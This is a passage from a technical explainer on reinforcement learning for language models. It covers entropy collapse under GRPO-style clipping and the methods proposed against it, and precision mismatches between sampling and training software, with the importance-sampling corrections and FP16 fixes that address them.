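Petrenko and colleagues trained models on AppWorld, a test in which an agent operates simulated apps, and on competition mathematics. Runs that kept more entropy throughout training generally scored higher, especially on AppWorld. A model trained with GRPO on one task and then moved to the other learned the second task poorly. Models trained with methods that preserved entropy did much better.

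*Not All Entropy Is Equal* found no such simple relationship. One method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its 3- and 7-billion-parameter models still solved 61% and 71% of the MATH-500 problems. The methods' ranking also changed with model size and the measure used. The findings may disagree because entropy measures every kind of variety. A model might keep its entropy high by varying its wording while always trying the same approach, which wouldn't help it discover a new solution.

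How much losing variety hurts probably depends on the task. A model that has to find new methods needs to keep trying unlikely actions, while one that already knows a good method for most of its problems may only need to use it more reliably. This fits the stronger results on AppWorld, which Petrenko and colleagues think requires more exploration.

#### Keeping the policy varied

One remedy is to change the clipping limits. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested the upper and lower limits separately. Removing the upper limit increased entropy, because unlikely tokens could then gain probability faster, while removing the lower limit reduced entropy.

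DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO, therefore raises the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28. The probability of a useful token can then rise from 0.1 to 0.34 in five batches, instead of to 0.25. In some of Petrenko and colleagues' runs, however, DAPO's entropy grew uncontrollably. Their method, ADAPO, measures entropy during training and raises or lowers the upper limit to keep entropy near its starting level.

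Another remedy acts on the tokens that reduce entropy most. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes two methods from Cui and colleagues that do this. Both select tokens whose log-probability and advantage are high together. Clip-Cov blocks the updates for a small number of these tokens, and KL-Cov penalizes changes to their probabilities. The 7-billion-parameter model that collapsed between steps 3,600 and 4,000 was trained with Clip-Cov, so protecting entropy this way doesn't guarantee stable training.

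Petrenko and colleagues' other method, REPO, changes the advantages themselves. In its general form, it takes a token's log-probability minus the average log-probability in that situation, multiplies this difference by β, and subtracts the result from the token's advantage. In the three-action example, action 3 has a log-probability of −2.41 and the average is −0.83. With β set to 0.1, action 3 gains 0.16 in advantage, while the most likely action loses 0.04. The software doubles β if entropy falls below its starting level and halves it if entropy rises above that level. A version of REPO beat GRPO, and ADAPO beat DAPO.

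In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of weighting right and wrong responses unequally. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 programming problems. Giving more weight to right responses made entropy collapse, because those responses resembled one another and drew the policy towards a narrow set of solutions.

Giving more weight to wrong responses kept entropy high and made early learning fast, but the gains didn't last. Wrong responses differed so much that their updates mostly cancelled, except in one shared direction, which suppressed tokens unrelated to code. In the 7-billion-parameter model, up to 90% of the total change was in the layer that computes the logits. The model could then improve in almost only one way, and its answers became less varied even though its entropy had stayed high, which is further evidence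 that entropy is a poor measure of useful variety.

The FADE method adjusts the weights during training according to recent entropy and pass rates. It reached its best accuracy 20,000 steps earlier than the best fixed weighting in the smaller model and 2,000 steps earlier in the larger one. It also gave the best combination of accuracy and variety on new programming problems and competition mathematics. The weights apply to whole responses, so the improvement didn't come from identifying which tokens deserved credit.

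### When two programs disagree about the same model

Most developers use one program to generate responses and another to train the model. According to Miahi and Belilovsky, specialised sampling software can generate responses up to 12 times faster than general training software. But the two programs don't always have the same weights. In one training run spread across several locations, sending a 32-billion-parameter model to the samplers took 14 minutes on average. If the samplers keep working during the transfer, their responses come from an older policy.

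Letting the samplers lag slightly behind the trainer can save enough time to justify the delay. Khatri and colleagues got the best results when they let the trainer run up to eight updates ahead of the samplers.

The programs can produce different results even with identical weights, because they may do the same calculation in a different order. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, the next number after 256 is 258, and 257 rounds to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding 256 gives 258. Many such differences can change a token's probability slightly.

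These errors matter because a response contains so many tokens. Suppose the trainer gives every token in a 10,000-token response a probability 0.1% higher than the sampler did. The two programs' probabilities for the whole response then differ by a factor of

1.001^10,000 ≈ 22,000

If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they mostly cancel. Their typical total is 0.1% × √10,000, so the two probabilities differ by only about 10%.

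A constant error is an extreme case. The trainer's probability divided by the sampler's averages exactly 1 over the tokens that the sampler might draw at any point, so the trainer can't give every possible token a higher probability than the sampler does. But the errors in a particular response can still be mostly in the same direction, for example if the two programs' probabilities for rare tokens differ in a consistent way and the response contains many of those tokens.

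#### Correcting for the difference

The policy gradient formula assumes that the actions came from the policy being trained. If they came from another policy, importance sampling can correct the average by multiplying each update by the action's probability under the policy being trained, divided by its probability under the policy that chose it. For example, if those probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2, the update is multiplied by 1.5.

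The exact correction for a whole response multiplies the ratios of all its tokens. In the extreme case above, one response would count 22,000 times and outweigh the rest of the batch. Developers therefore usually correct each token separately and limit the ratio, which makes the correction less accurate but far more stable.

How the ratio is limited can affect the result. PPO and GRPO stop learning from a token once its ratio passes the limit in the direction of the update. CISPO, which is part of ScaleRL, keeps learning from the token and only caps its weight. In Khatri and colleagues' basic set-up, CISPO had a much higher ceiling than DAPO. In the full ScaleRL recipe, the two had similar ceilings, but CISPO learned more efficiently and was less sensitive to the choice of limit.

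GSPO clips whole responses based on their average ratio per token, with limits of about 0.03% below 1 and 0.04% above. If the ratio used the sampler's probabilities, a constant error of 0.1% would exceed the upper limit. Training would then stop reinforcing right responses but continue to suppress wrong ones. The same error would hardly affect GRPO, which has a limit of 20% for each token.

#### Using more precise numbers

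A simpler approach is to make the errors smaller, which Khatri and colleagues did by having both programs compute the logits in a 32-bit format. This raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in their basic set-up. In the full ScaleRL recipe, it made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model but still helped a larger one, so other parts of the recipe seem to protect against some of the same errors.

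*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) recommends replacing bfloat16 with FP16, another 16-bit format. FP16 covers a smaller range of numbers but represents them about eight times more precisely. The paper reports that this change almost eliminated the mismatch and made training faster and more stable. It describes the mismatch as fundamentally a problem of precision, although greater precision can't fix the part of the mismatch that comes from sampling with older weights.

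Petrenko and colleagues found a related error within the training program. Common software rounds two log-probabilities to bfloat16 before subtracting them to calculate a probability ratio. For a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the log-probability is about −9.2, and bfloat16 values near that number are 0.0625 apart. Rounding can therefore change the ratio by about 6%, nearly a third of the 20% change that the clip allows. For a token with a probability of 0.1, the largest error is about 1.6%.

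Rounding errors also raise the ratio slightly on average, because an error of +0.06 in its logarithm increases the ratio by 6.2%, while an error of -0.06 reduces it by only 5.8%. Useful but unlikely tokens then reach the upper limit too early, and the lower limit takes effect less often than it should. Both effects reduce entropy. When Petrenko and colleagues corrected the rounding and switched to FP16, DAPO's entropy on AppWorld rose instead of collapsing.

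With FP16, the simple on-policy method RLOO also achieved the best scores in the study. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 79% of AppWorld's normal test tasks and 71% of the harder ones, the highest published results at the time. More complicated methods may therefore seem better partly because they compensate for avoidable errors.

### What better credit would leave unsolved

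If the software knew the true advantage of every token, updates would be much less noisy. Training would then need fewer episodes and could probably take larger steps. This would also reduce the gradient inaccuracy that Ilyas and colleagues measured and make some harmful updates less likely.

Perfect credit would barely help a policy that has already collapsed. If almost every continuation fails, no single token changes the chance of success by much, so nearly all the true advantages are close to zero. To recover, the policy would need an easier problem, a demonstration or an earlier copy of its weights. Perfect credit also wouldn't prevent the loss of variety in the algebra example, because that calculation already used exact gradients. And if the sampler's policy differed from the trainer's, the software would still apply the right credit to actions drawn from the wrong policy.

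Khatri and colleagues' experiments suggest that these other causes can matter a lot. Changing how the software averaged updates over tokens and responses, or how it scaled advantages, mostly affected the speed of learning. Changing the precision of the logits raised the ceiling by nine percentage points in the basic set-up, without changing how rewards became advantages. However, all the methods they compared gave every token in a response the same advantage, so the experiments didn't measure how much the ceiling would have risen with finer credit.
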